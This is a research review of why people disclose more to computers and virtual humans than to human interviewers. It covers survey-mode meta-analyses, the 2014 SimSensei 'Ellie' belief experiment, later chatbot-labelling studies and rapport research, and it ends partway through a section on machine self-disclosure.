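# Why people disclose more to virtual humans, and what that implies for how assistants handle data

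## What counts as self-disclosure to a machine, and how it is measured

Self-disclosure is telling another party personal information about oneself. The other party can be a machine, as when people answer private questions on computer forms or confide in chatbots and animated characters that talk back. Researchers measure self-disclosure by how much a person tells, how intimate the information is, or both.

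Since the 1960s, doctors and survey researchers have reported that the same person may admit more to a machine than to a clinician. This is puzzling because the clinician sometimes saw the answers anyway. In the first computer interview with patients, at the University of Wisconsin in 1965, the computer printed a summary for the patient's own physician. The effect matters in practice now that AI assistants have faces and voices, because a system that draws out more than a person would tell a human also holds more information about that person.

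### Terms

A virtual human is a computer-generated character with a face or body that converses with people. Researchers also call it an "embodied conversational agent". In research, an avatar is a character that a person controls, but companies use the word for any animated character in a product. An embodied assistant is an AI assistant with a face, an animated body or a robot body, and usually a voice. A voice-only agent speaks and listens but has no face or body.

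Participants in an experiment often cannot tell whether software or a person is running the character in front of them. The Wizard of Oz method uses this uncertainty by having a hidden person operate a system that the researchers may present as automatic. The researchers can then keep the character's behaviour much the same and vary only the belief in an observer, meaning the participant's belief that a person is following their answers live. That belief could affect what people disclose because of impression management, the shaping of one's answers to look good to others. Someone might also open up for a separate reason, rapport, which is the sense that a conversation partner is attentive and responsive.

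Other terms describe what happens to the answers. Data minimisation means collecting and using only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Retention is how long an organisation keeps data, and in which copies, before deleting them. Consent is a person's agreement to have their data collected and used, given with some knowledge of what that involves. Inferred data are things a system works out about a person, such as mood, that the person never stated.

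The link between disclosure and data handling is an old concern. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, warned that if computers give people a false sense of privacy, the world has discovered "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people". They thought computer forms might need stronger warnings than paper ones, and doubted that new wording alone would be enough.

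### The first computer interviews

In *Patient-Computer Dialogue* (2000), the physician Warner Slack describes how the Wisconsin group programmed a small laboratory computer to take allergy histories. Patients answered on-screen questions by pressing keys, and each answer determined the next question. In a formal study, patients gave the computer more relevant medical information than they had given their doctors.

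Allergies are not a shameful subject, though, so some of that gain may have come from thoroughness. A program asks every patient every relevant question and does not run late. One user of a later program, for urinary infections, told the researchers, "No doctor has ever been as thorough with me as your machine".

The evidence on embarrassment begins with a 1968 paper by Slack and L. J. Van Cura on patients' reactions. Slack's lecture slides, *Cybermedicine* (2018), summarize its finding that patients often said potentially embarrassing matters were easier to tell the computer than the doctor. These patients reported how easy disclosure felt, which doesn't measure how much they disclosed. In 1973, John Greist and colleagues described a computer interview for suicide risk, which the 22 patients who took it preferred to talking with a physician. Weisband and Kiesler cite this work as evidence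 that patients gave a computer honest answers, but patients can prefer the computer without telling it anything more.

*Asking Sensitive Questions* (Tourangeau and Smith, 1996) reviews a 1977 comparison by R. W. Lucas and colleagues, in which men in treatment reported drinking 30 per cent more alcohol when a computer asked than when medical staff did. A British survey found a similar gap, about 35 per cent, between answers given to a computer and to an interviewer.

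Survey organisations later developed audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), in which a computer plays recorded questions through earphones and the respondent keys in the answers directly. Tourangeau and Smith tested it on adults aged 18 to 45 in Cook County, Illinois, with 339 interviews in the analysis. They randomly assigned households to one of three methods: an interviewer read the questions from a laptop and typed the answers, the respondent read the screen and typed, or the respondent did the same while also hearing the questions. When respondents typed for themselves, the interviewer did paperwork and had instructions not to look at the screen.

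When an interviewer asked the questions, 44.8 per cent of respondents said they had ever used marijuana, compared with 58.0 per cent on a silent screen and 66.3 per cent on a screen with audio. Reports of anal sex in the past five years rose from 4.8 to 9.8 to 20.2 per cent across the same three conditions. The increase from silent screen to audio is less certain than the increase from interviewer to silent screen. It was not statistically significant for any of the drug questions, and the audio interviews used faster laptops, which at first went to a separate set of interviewers.

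An experiment by Jobe and colleagues, which Tourangeau and Smith also review, suggests that the absence of an interviewer matters more than the use of a computer. The researchers questioned 1,000 Chicago women on computer or on paper, with either an interviewer asking the questions or the woman filling in the answers herself. Answering without an interviewer clearly raised reporting, especially of sexual behaviour, while using a computer made little difference.

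### What researchers count

Most of these studies measure disclosure by counting the symptoms or behaviours that people admit. Counting suits fixed questions and gives percentages that are easy to compare. But it misses anything outside those questions, which may be a lot. Of more than 3,200 hospital employees who took one of Slack's health interviews, about half said they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than the questions covered.

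A count of admissions also gives smoking the same weight as heroin use. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, graded questions by sensitivity to address this. For each question in a large American survey of young people, they divided the number who skipped it by the number who answered yes. Smoking scored 0.07 on this index and heroin use 0.63. The index is rough, since people also skip questions that bore or confuse them.

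Conversations with virtual humans are open-ended, so researchers can ask judges to rate the transcripts for breadth (how many areas of life the person touched on) and depth (how intimate the details were). These ratings can distinguish mentioning a divorce from describing one. They depend on what the judges consider intimate, so it matters whether several judges agree and whether they knew which transcripts came from conversations with a machine. Counting words is easier and needs no judgement, but a talkative person can speak for ten minutes without revealing anything, and an answer as short as "yes, twice" can reveal something very private. Word counts also rise when the interviewer asks more follow-up questions.

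Some experimenters ask people how willing they would be to disclose. This is easy to do, but it records only an intention, which people may not act on when they face the actual question. Others use questionnaires about the supposed causes of holding back. A scale for fear of negative evaluation measures how much a person worries about the judgement of others. An impression-management scale typically lists virtues that hardly anybody has, such as never telling a lie. Respondents who claim too many of them are scored as presenting themselves too favourably, even if they are unusually virtuous and answered truthfully. Neither scale measures disclosure itself, since a participant may feel at ease with a machine and still tell it no more than they would tell a stranger.

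### Whether more is truer

Survey researchers usually assume that a higher rate of admission is a more accurate one. Gnambs and Kaspar call this "more is better" assumption mostly untested, though there is good reason to accept it for behaviour that people hide. Surveys have put smoking rates up to nine percentage points lower than biological tests do. Tourangeau and Smith note that estimates based on clinic records suggest respondents to one large American survey reported fewer than half of their abortions.

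Few studies have checked people's answers against outside evidence, but most of those found that people answered more accurately on a computer. In one that Gnambs and Kaspar describe, researchers compared students' answers with university records and found that students hid their bad grades less often in a web survey than on the telephone. In another, sexual behaviour reported in an audio self-interview predicted actual infections better than behaviour reported to an interviewer.

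Reports of the number of sex partners show that a higher figure is not always more accurate. In a closed population, men and women must have the same total number of opposite-sex partners, yet men consistently report more. Tourangeau and Smith expected privacy to move the two sexes in opposite directions, since men may gain by inflating the number and women by shrinking it. Women reported more partners when they typed their own answers than when they faced an interviewer. With audio, the increase was 64 to 88 per cent, depending on the period asked about. Men who typed their answers without audio reported 10 to 46 per cent fewer partners than men who faced an interviewer, and these lower figures are probably more accurate. However, the difference between the sexes in how they responded to the method was not statistically significant on its own, and the pattern appeared mainly among people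 who had just read statements disapproving of casual sex.

A rise in admissions suggests candour only where people have a reason to under-report. It can also mislead because some people exaggerate to win sympathy. Gnambs and Kaspar cite work in which anonymity made people report more undesirable behaviour, but less accurately, perhaps because nobody would hold them to account. Weisband and Kiesler point out that early computer questionnaires often gave no way to change an answer, so some disclosures may have been mistakes that people would have erased on paper. This is also a problem for whoever stores the answers, because the record doesn't show which disclosures were mistakes.

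### What the pooled comparisons found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, and to do so it needs a common scale. The usual one is the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Weisband and Kiesler started from

g = (average disclosure on computer − average disclosure in the comparison) ÷ pooled standard deviation

and corrected g for the bias of small samples to get d. They then gave more weight to studies with more precise estimates. A positive value means that people told the computer more.

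Across 39 studies published from 1969 to 1994, the average effect was d = .33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of .28 to .39. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person at the computer disclosed more than about 63 per cent of the comparison group did, against 50 per cent if the computer had no effect. The results varied widely between studies. After Weisband and Kiesler removed six outlying studies, the rest were roughly consistent and the average fell to .21.

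The effect depended most on what the computer replaced. It was .62 compared with a face-to-face interview and .20 compared with a paper form, which fits the Chicago result that most of the gain comes from removing the interviewer. The effect was also larger for sensitive questions (.35) than for others (.16), and among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler took the patient result as a sign that people who depend on others' decisions value privacy more, but they conceded that patients may also have known less about computers.

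The effect averaged .63 in studies up to 1982 and was significantly smaller in those from 1992 to 1994, even when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. Growing familiarity with computers did not explain the decline well in their data, because students, who presumably knew computers best, showed no smaller an effect than other adults. They suspected that changes in the look of the forms might explain the decline, but too few of the original papers described their screens for them to check.

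Gnambs and Kaspar compared paper and computer only where respondents filled in the answers themselves, and only for behaviours such as drug use, sexual practices and delinquency. They pooled 460 results from 48 samples, covering more than 125,000 people. The combined effect was 1.19. They call this an odds ratio, but their formula divides the proportion who admitted a behaviour on computer by the proportion who admitted it on paper. So if 20 per cent admit something on paper, about 24 per cent would admit it on a computer. The effect was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for substance use. It was smaller and not significant for delinquency and for having been a victim of abuse.

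Being alone made the largest difference of the survey conditions tested. In the American samples, the estimated ratio was 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for people with other test takers nearby. The gap between computer and paper was larger for more sensitive behaviours. Neither recorded audio nor the absence of a supervisor increased the gap. The predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005.

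Other pooled results are close to zero. A 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, mainly of personality and social desirability scales, found only a small and generally insignificant advantage for computers over paper. A later review, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, combined three sets of studies, on social desirability, personality traits and psychopathology, and found an overall effect of 0.01.

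The findings probably conflict partly because people were disclosing different things. Agreeing that one is sometimes untidy carries little risk on paper or on screen, whereas admitting to cocaine use may carry a lot. This can't fully explain the conflict, because questions about psychopathology are sensitive by most standards. The most cautious interpretation is that replacing paper with a screen has a small effect, largely limited to behaviour that people have a reason to hide, while removing a human interviewer has a larger one.

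Gnambs and Kaspar left out every study that could link answers to a named person, because earlier research suggested that the computer's advantage appears only under anonymity. So their results may also not apply to assistants tied to a user account, which do not offer anonymity.

### Judge removed, or judge replaced

One explanation of these results is that people worry less about looking good when nobody is there to disapprove. Weisband and Kiesler derived several of their predictions from this idea, and the large effect relative to face-to-face interviews supports it. People need not feel more anonymous for the explanation to hold. In one experiment that Gnambs and Kaspar discuss, people thought they were equally hard to identify on paper and on computer, but expected their answers to stay more private from others on the computer. If this explanation is right, disclosure to a virtual human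 should depend on whether the user thinks a person is behind it. Lucas and colleagues varied this belief in a 2014 experiment.

The rival explanation starts from work by Clifford Nass and colleagues. Their central thesis, according to Tourangeau (2001), is that "people treat computers as social actors not as inanimate tools". In their experiments, a voice was enough to make people apply gender stereotypes to a computer, and even the wording of a text-based tutor could produce reactions like those people have to one another. If this is right, people may also manage impressions in front of a machine, and do so more as it becomes more like a person. A face or a voice could then reverse some of the gain in candour from using a computer, even when users know that nobody is watching.

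The early evidence is mixed. When Slack's group asked patients to compare the computer with their doctors, some said they preferred the computer and also said they preferred the doctor, "apparently not wanting to hurt anyone's feelings". People who are polite to a machine may well want it to think well of them. Yet the recorded human voice in audio self-interviews did not make people more guarded, and in Cook County the interviews that used it had the highest rates of admission. People did reveal less to an early talking face on a screen.

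Survey comparisons cannot show why people answer a computer differently, because replacing an interviewer with a laptop removes a face, a voice and a listener's judgement all at once. Weisband and Kiesler concluded that researchers should stop treating the "computer interview" as a single thing and find out which of its features change people's answers.

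## The belief that no person is watching

A virtual human allows a cleaner comparison than a survey does. Every participant can talk to the same character with nobody else in the room, and the experimenter can tell some that a person is listening and others that only software is. A team at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which builds virtual humans, ran this experiment and published it twice in 2014. *It's Only a Computer*, a May conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reported questionnaire results. In August, a journal version by Lucas and colleagues added ratings of how participants behaved.

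The team distinguished the "mere presence" of a human interviewer in the room from "mere belief," the belief that someone is observing. There was already some evidence that mere belief matters by itself. C. F. Turner and colleagues had survey interviewers read questions aloud while respondents wrote their answers on a separate sheet and sealed it in an envelope. People answered more honestly this way, even though they knew someone would read the sheet later. A live listener may therefore inhibit people more than a future reader does, which might also explain why patients could be frank with a computer whose printout went to their doctor.

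### The 2014 experiment

The researchers recruited 239 adults aged 18 to 65 through the classified advertising site Craigslist. Each participant spoke with Ellie, the character in the SimSensei mental health screening system. Ellie began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, then asked about symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, and finished with more pleasant subjects, such as what the person was proud of. Ellie nodded, smiled and offered sympathy in every condition to keep rapport roughly constant.

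The design varied both who participants believed controlled Ellie and who really did. The experimenter explained the system with pictures and a short script. In the computer version, participants heard that artificial intelligence ran the conversation, using speech recognition and a series of equations to pick the best reply, and that the character "preserves your anonymity". In the human version, they heard that Ellie was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would "be able to see and hear you on this screen" and choose from a set of recorded questions and responses. This script also promised anonymity, and both groups were told that nobody else would be in the room.

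Some participants talked to a fully automatic Ellie and others to a Wizard of Oz version, regardless of which script they had heard. In the Wizard of Oz version, a hidden operator decided when Ellie should speak, ask a follow-up question, express sympathy or nod. The operators were not supposed to know which script the participant had heard, so the researchers discarded 21 sessions in which they found out.

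They also discarded everyone who, when asked after the interview who had controlled Ellie, contradicted the script. That left 154 people, 77 for each script. Of the 154, 57 had talked to the operated version and 97 to the automatic one. The researchers excluded another nine sessions because the automatic system had failed. The published statistics fit a final sample of 145, or 134 for the fear questionnaire, which 11 people did not complete.

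Dropping the 64 recruits who did not believe the script, more than a quarter of the total, weakens the design. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but selecting people by what they believed at the end may undo that. Someone who heard the puppet script and then met a clumsy automatic Ellie could easily have concluded that no person was involved. The participants who stayed in the puppet group may have been unusually trusting, or unusually quick to feel watched.

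### How large the effect was

After the interview, participants filled in a scale for fear of negative evaluation, reworded to ask about the conversation with Ellie. Those who thought a computer controlled Ellie averaged 16.54, and those who thought a person did averaged 18.61. On the impression-management scale, the averages were 56.29 and 59.76, respectively. Both differences were in the predicted direction. A companion scale for self-deception showed no significant difference, which makes sense if an observer affects how people present themselves to others but not how honest they are with themselves.

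Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.75 for fear, which would be fairly large. Their own test statistic implies about half of that. The statistic, F, compares the gap between group averages with the variation inside the groups. When two groups are about the same size,

d ≈ 2 × √(F ÷ degrees of freedom) = 2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.39

The averages and standard errors in the paper give nearly the same figure, 0.38. The formula also reproduces the paper's effect sizes for ratings of the system's usability and comes close for impression management (0.33 against a reported 0.37). So the 0.75 is probably a mistake. At d = 0.39, the average person who believed a computer was operating the system was less afraid than about 65 per cent of those who believed a human was. At d = 0.75, the figure would have been 77 per cent.

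The impression-management result is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the script had no effect) of .05, but recalculating it from the F value gives about .051, just above the usual threshold. A modest effect is still believable. It would be about the size of the average advantage of .33 that Weisband and Kiesler found for computers over other methods, although they measured disclosure and these scales measure how people felt about it.

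### What participants did

Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had only participants' own reports of their inclination to disclose. Participants also completed the impression-management scale after the conversation, so their scores reflect how they answered a questionnaire and are only indirect evidence of how they had answered Ellie.

The journal version partly filled the gap. An outside observer judged how willing participants were to disclose when answering certain sensitive questions. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, one question was how close they were to their family. Abrams (2014), in the university press release *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, lists harder ones, including what participants felt guilty about and what they wished they could erase from memory. The observer rated people as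 more open when they believed Ellie was automatic. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) adds that facial-expression software supported this result, since these participants showed more intense sadness on video.

The ratings make the experiment considerably more persuasive because they don't depend on participants' later accounts of themselves. But they are ratings of openness, so they can't show whether people revealed facts they would otherwise have hidden, and nobody checked the answers against records.

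Some participants volunteered their own explanations. One who had been told that people were controlling Ellie complained about the people in the next room: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another, who believed Ellie was automated, said they had shared a lot of personal things because "a human being would be judgmental".

The participants in the experiment were not patients, and all of them talked to the same virtual human. The experiment therefore did not test the press release's claim that patients disclose more readily to virtual humans than to actual ones. It also did not compare a virtual human with a plain computer form. Gratch and colleagues thought a character might well make people more guarded than a form does, because people tend to treat humanlike machines as social partners.

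### Belief against fact

Whether a person was actually operating Ellie made no significant difference to participants' fear or impression management. Fear scores averaged 17.19 with the hidden operator and 17.95 with the automatic system, and impression-management scores averaged 57.68 and 58.38. Participants did rate the operated version as more usable, giving it 73.85 out of 100 compared with 67.16 for the automatic one, probably because the automatic one made more errors.

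This comparison helps rule out the explanation that people disclosed more simply because they relax with whichever version runs better. It also means that people held back because of what they thought was happening. A company could have staff listen to conversations with an assistant, and users would be almost as candid as long as they didn't know, which raises an obvious problem for consent.

However, the lack of a difference is uncertain because there were so few Wizard of Oz sessions. The fear scores are compatible with anything from the automatic version lowering fear by about one point to raising it by about two and a half, a range that includes an effect as large as the script's. The experiment therefore gives evidence that participants' beliefs about who was in control matter, but it doesn't rule out an effect of whether a person was actually in control.

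### When people tell a "human" more

Later researchers have mostly used text chatbots and varied whether they tell participants that their partner is an AI or a person. Several of their results are in the opposite direction from those of the 2014 experiment.

Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults chat with two partners in random order. One introduced itself as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both were the same chatbot following the same script. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). The topics were personal but ordinary, such as work, social life, health and goals.

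Most of the participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of believing that a person is watching. Laban attributes it to the framing, arguing that a human name and introduction were enough to make people respond more sociably. Alternatively, because each person met both partners, some may have guessed the purpose of the study and obliged by treating Sam as the human. With 22 people and a word count as the main measure, the finding is only suggestive. Answers to Chatbot D12 were also more emotional, both positively and negatively, despite being shorter, which complicates the main result.

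Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions, for instance about their most treasured memory. The participants, students aged 18 to 35, thought they were chatting live, but the replies had been written before the experiment began, some by real students and the others by Google's PaLM 2 language model in the role of invented students. In the part of the research that varied the label, 334 people read human or AI replies that were labelled either correctly or incorrectly.

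People who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it afterwards than people who thought it was human, averaging 3.72 against 4.17 on a nine-point scale. They also wrote less, about 182 words against 198. But the two groups' self-disclosure scores were nearly identical, at 34.14 and 34.05 respectively (p = .823).

The score is a proportion. Software counts words about the self, emotions and social life and divides by the total number of words. If the proportion is the same and the answers are 8 per cent shorter, people told the "AI" slightly less overall. The score is also a crude guide to intimacy. "I love my friends" would score very high, whereas "the drinking started again in March" would probably score low. The experiment does show that the AI label made people put in less effort without making their answers less personal in style.

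The wording of the replies had its own effect on disclosure. In the other part of the research, all participants believed that their partner was human. When the questions were personal, their self-disclosure scores were higher if the AI had written the replies (34.80 against 33.26). This difference was only just significant and rests on six AI and six human sets of replies. The AI's invented students also talked about themselves and their feelings more than the real students did, and participants tended to disclose more to partners who disclosed more. These results suggest that a chatbot's wording can make up for some of the disclosure lost when it is labelled as a chatbot.

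Different labels for a machine can also affect disclosure differently. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on conversational interfaces, cites an experiment on recommendation systems in which Wang and colleagues found that people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant". Cox also cites work by Sundar and Kim on the "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. The more strongly participants held this assumption, the more likely they were to give a conversational system personal information. If that is right, the average effect of a label will depend on how many people in the sample think this way about machines, which may change from year to year.

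### Fear of judgement and the wish to be understood

The topic may explain why these results differ. People fear judgement when a subject carries stigma, so they disclose more if they think no person is there. When the subject is ordinary and they have little to fear, they care more about whether someone is interested and understands, and they make more effort for a human.

Much of the evidence fits. The computer script did better when Ellie asked about guilt and regret, while the human label did better when Warren-Smith and colleagues asked about work and goals. Kleinert and colleagues asked personal questions, but not shameful ones. They also excluded anyone with mental health difficulties or a drug or alcohol problem, so the people likely to have the most to hide did not take part. In older research on computer forms, the computer's advantage was also about twice as large for sensitive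 questions as for others.

Differences between people are also consistent with this. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes a study in which people were less tense with a robot than with a human, with benefits for those who were socially anxious. Socially anxious people should gain most when no one is judging them, though feeling less tense is not the same as disclosing more. The same paper reports that Laban's group had earlier found people sharing more with a human than with a humanoid robot.

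*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 2,400 people in Japan that covered both motives. Shibuya examined how two perceptions of AI related to whether respondents had consulted one about matters they could not tell others. The first, "perceived non-humanity", meant choosing the statement that, because the partner is not human, one needn't worry about what it thinks. The second, "structural similarity", meant agreeing that the AI's reasoning or way of talking resembled one's own, which Shibuya connects with a sense of being understood.

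| Perception of the AI | People | Had told it something they could not tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| Similar reasoning only | 262 | 16.8% |
| No need to worry what it thinks only | 91 | 40.7% |
| Both | 61 | 52.5% |

Relief from judgement is much more strongly associated with disclosure than being understood is. People who perceived only relief from judgement had 7.05 times the baseline odds of disclosure, and those who perceived only being understood had 2.08 times. People who perceived both had 11.35 times the baseline odds (confidence interval 6.71 to 19.20), so being understood adds something to relief from judgement. There is no sign that the two reinforce each other, since the odds would be about 14.7 times the baseline if the two associations simply multiplied.

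The survey can't establish cause and effect. People who have already confided in an AI may pick "I don't have to worry what they think" because it describes their experience, and the two survey items come close to asking the same thing. Shibuya had to use questions a marketing group had written for other purposes, and presents the results only as associations. Although the percentages are strong, 220 of the 289 people who had told an AI something they could not tell others had not chosen the statement about judgement. Some of them may still have agreed with it, but fear of judgement was evidently not the first reason that came to mind for most of the 289.

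Shibuya expected the pattern to be stronger among men in their thirties and forties, on the theory that social roles make them hold back. Disclosure among these men was 6.3 per cent in the baseline group and 38.9 per cent among those with both perceptions. The odds ratio, 9.40, was no higher than in the whole sample.

### A stigmatised topic where the chatbot did worst

An experiment designed around stigma challenges the topic explanation. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. The consultation ended with a highly stigmatized question: whether they ever saw or heard things that others did not. Some participants saw the conversation on a phone screen with "Dr. Johnny Doe", some saw the same words from an AI called "MindGuideBot", and some imagined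 having the conversation face to face with a doctor.

Willingness to disclose was highest face to face (4.78), lower with the doctor on the phone (4.23) and lowest with the chatbot (3.85). Participants also rated how free from restraint and judgement they would feel, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. If a chatbot removes the fear of judgement, the ratings should have been highest for MindGuideBot.

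Comparing the doctor on the phone with the chatbot tests the effect of the label, because only the identity of the partner changed. The difference was not significant (p = .150). People did clearly prefer the idea of a face-to-face consultation. The label also may not have worked very well. When asked whether they had chatted with "a machine-based agent", people in the chatbot group gave an average agreement of 5.92 out of 7, while those who had seen the doctor's messages gave 5.12. The second group may have considered a doctor on a phone "machine-based", or many of them may have doubted that Dr. Doe was real.

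The experiment is also weak evidence about behaviour, because participants read someone else's conversation and predicted what they would do themselves. Most people probably expect to be honest with a doctor in person, yet the survey research found that they admitted less face to face. The experiment is better evidence about expectations, and participants did not expect a medical chatbot to make them feel freer.

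Alsaad and colleagues suggest that in health care, distrust of AI outweighs any relief from judgement, because patients see a chatbot as unaccountable or worry about their data. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they did not measure trust or privacy concerns. It also highlights a point missing from the topic explanation, that people weigh the possible benefits of disclosing to a listener as well as the risks. Cox argues for a framework based on this weighing, while acknowledging that findings in the field conflict.

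The "human" also differed between these experiments. In the 2014 study, it was a stranger in another room who watched the participant's face on a screen and offered nothing in return. One participant described this as people "listening in". Sam was a friendly research assistant, the partners in the Fast Friends Procedure told participants about their own lives, and Dr. Doe could presumably have helped. An unseen watcher adds risk and no benefit, so it's not surprising that people were more open without one. They might accept some embarrassment to talk to a doctor or a sympathetic stranger.

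This account fits the results better than topic alone, but it was constructed to fit them. The experiments differed in too many other ways to settle the matter. One used speech and a camera while others used text, and some counted words while others asked about fear or willingness. None of them varied both the label and the sensitivity of the topic. Kleinert and colleagues came closest, but they compared small talk with personal questions only under the human label, and compared the labels only for personal questions. The wider literature is fairly small. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a systematic review and meta-analysis of the factors behind disclosure to AI, included 21 quantitative studies from an initial 2,197 citations.

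For now, the 2014 finding is best taken narrowly. People asked about painful subjects were less guarded when they thought no person was following the conversation. This does not mean that the label "you are talking to an AI" will have the same effect. From that label, users learn who is answering, but not who may be listening or who will read the conversation later. The 2014 script combined information about who was answering and who was listening, and none of these experiments varied what participants believed about later readers.

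## Attentive listening, and what clinical interviews show

The 2014 experiment varied what participants believed about who was listening, but kept Ellie's nods and sympathy much the same for everyone. Other researchers have varied the listening itself. If attentive listening alone makes people disclose more, they should tell a virtual human more than they would write on an anonymous form, even though nobody is watching in either case.

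*Don't Just Stare at Me!* (Wang and Gratch, 2010) uses an account of rapport by the psychologists Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal, who say it arises when two people are attentive, positive and coordinated with each other. Positivity is easy to script, but coordination is harder for a machine because it depends on timing, and a nod at the wrong moment suggests that the listener isn't following.

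### How SimSensei conducts an interview

DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014), in *SimSensei Kiosk*, describe how they built the system behind Ellie. They first recorded 120 face-to-face interviews and noted that, besides asking questions, the interviewers murmured acknowledgement, showed surprise or sympathy, and asked for more at key moments to keep people talking. Next, two hidden operators ran Ellie through 140 interviews. One chose Ellie's words from 191 set utterances and the other chose from 23 nods, smiles and similar behaviours, because a single operator struggled to do both. The team then wrote rules to replace the operators and tried the automatic version on 91 people.

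In the automatic version, webcams, a Microsoft Kinect motion sensor and a microphone pick up the person's behaviour, according to Rizzo, Lucas and colleagues (2016). Software tracks the person's head, smiles and voice, and uses these signals to time Ellie's nods and smiles. It also uses them to estimate the person's distress.

Speech recognition turns each answer into text, which four classifiers then sort. One identifies the type of utterance, such as a statement or a "yes". Another spots expected replies to small talk, such as the name of a city, and a third handles replies to particular questions, such as how close the person is to their family. The remaining classifier judges whether the answer is positive or negative, using a dictionary of about 117,000 entries:

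word score = average, over all the word's entries, of (positive score − negative score)

The software averages these scores across the answer and labels the answer positive or negative if the average passes a threshold. It treats one- or two-word answers, and any answer containing a negation, as neutral because the method often misclassifies them, which could lead Ellie to offer sympathy for good news.

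The software uses simple rules to choose Ellie's responses from about 100 fixed utterances, and these can be enough to produce an exchange that looks like attentive listening. In one example, Ellie asked how a participant had been feeling lately, and the participant replied, "Not good at all". Because the answer lasted less than four seconds, Ellie asked, "Can you tell me about that?" The participant then spoke at length about having recently left prison and feeling that life was not where it was supposed to be. The software used a word list to score this answer as negative, and Ellie said, "I'm sorry".

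Ellie has 60 main questions and asks them in a mostly fixed order. The easy opening questions build rapport before the clinical ones, and the pleasant closing questions are meant to improve the person's mood before they leave.

The automatic version's rules are cruder than the operators' judgement. The operators could have Ellie say "wow!", but the team dropped expressions of surprise from the automatic version because choosing the right moment often required real understanding. The team also limited Ellie's listening behaviour to nods and smiles, reasoning that a missing reaction does less harm than a wrong one.

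Participants rated Ellie a better listener with the operators (4.10 on a five-point scale) than without them (3.56). But they were just as willing to share information with the automatic version (4.07 against 4.03), and there was no significant difference in how much personal information they thought they had shared. This is a first sign that better listening may improve people's opinion of the listener without changing what they disclose. However, these are self-reports, and the willingness ratings were already high enough to leave little room for improvement.

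### Timing and social anxiety

*Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) proposed that rapport depends on the timing of positive feedback as well as its frequency. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites two later experiments that support this, in which virtual interviewers created more rapport when they gave feedback at appropriate moments than when they gave it at random.

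Untimely feedback from a virtual human may also increase social anxiety, as Kang, Gratch and Wang (2008) found in *Does the Contingency of Agents’ Nonverbal Feedback Affect Users’ Social Anxiety?*. This anxiety was associated with less rapport, more embarrassment and worse performance. They had not yet looked at disclosure.

In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch (2010) studied 108 adults from Los Angeles. Each participant imagined meeting a possible flatmate and answered ten increasingly personal questions, including one about their most common sexual fantasy. A third saw the interviewer on ordinary video, a third saw a video filtered down to outlines, and a third saw a virtual human that nodded and shifted posture in response to the participant's voice and head movements. Two coders rated how intimate the answers were.

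People with higher social anxiety disclosed more to the virtual human. Each additional standard deviation of social anxiety went with about half a standard deviation more disclosure (β = 0.48). Social anxiety explained 19 per cent of the variation in disclosure, on top of what two measures of self-consciousness explained. On video, social anxiety and disclosure were not significantly linked. The result with the virtual human contrasts with earlier research, which had found that socially anxious people disclose less than others face to face.

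Well-timed nods may be the cause, but the experiment can't show this because it had no virtual human with badly timed nods. Another possible cause is that people in the virtual human group expected an animated figure to hide their face, since the researchers had told participants that the interviewer would see them in the same form as they saw the interviewer. Expecting to be hidden could by itself have relaxed someone who worries about how they look. The reason can't be that they believed no person was there, because the researchers had told everyone in this group that another participant controlled the character.

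The statistics also don't fully support Kang and Gratch's conclusion that anxious people disclosed more to the virtual human than on video. They tested for a link between anxiety and disclosure within each group of 36, but did not report whether the link was significantly stronger in one group than in another. A link can reach significance in one small group and miss it in another by chance.

### When the machine discloses first

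People tend to share personal information with someone who has shared it with them. In 2000, Youngme Moon tested whether they also do this with computers, using a marketing interview shown in plain text on a screen, with questions that grew steadily more intimate. When the computer introduced its questions with information about itself, people disclosed more to it and liked it better.

Kang and Gratch (2014), in *Exploring users’ social responses to computer counseling interviewers’ behavior*, adapted Moon's interview for a virtual human. They assigned 171 people to nine groups of 19, combining three types of interviewer with three amounts of self-disclosure. The interviewer was a character that nodded, a character that stared without nodding, or a voice alone. It talked about itself before all ten questions, before the first three, or not at all. To avoid deceiving participants with an invented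 human life, the researchers gave it the life story of a computer program. For example, it said that it sometimes crashed at the worst possible moment and that it expected a newer program to replace it within a year or two.

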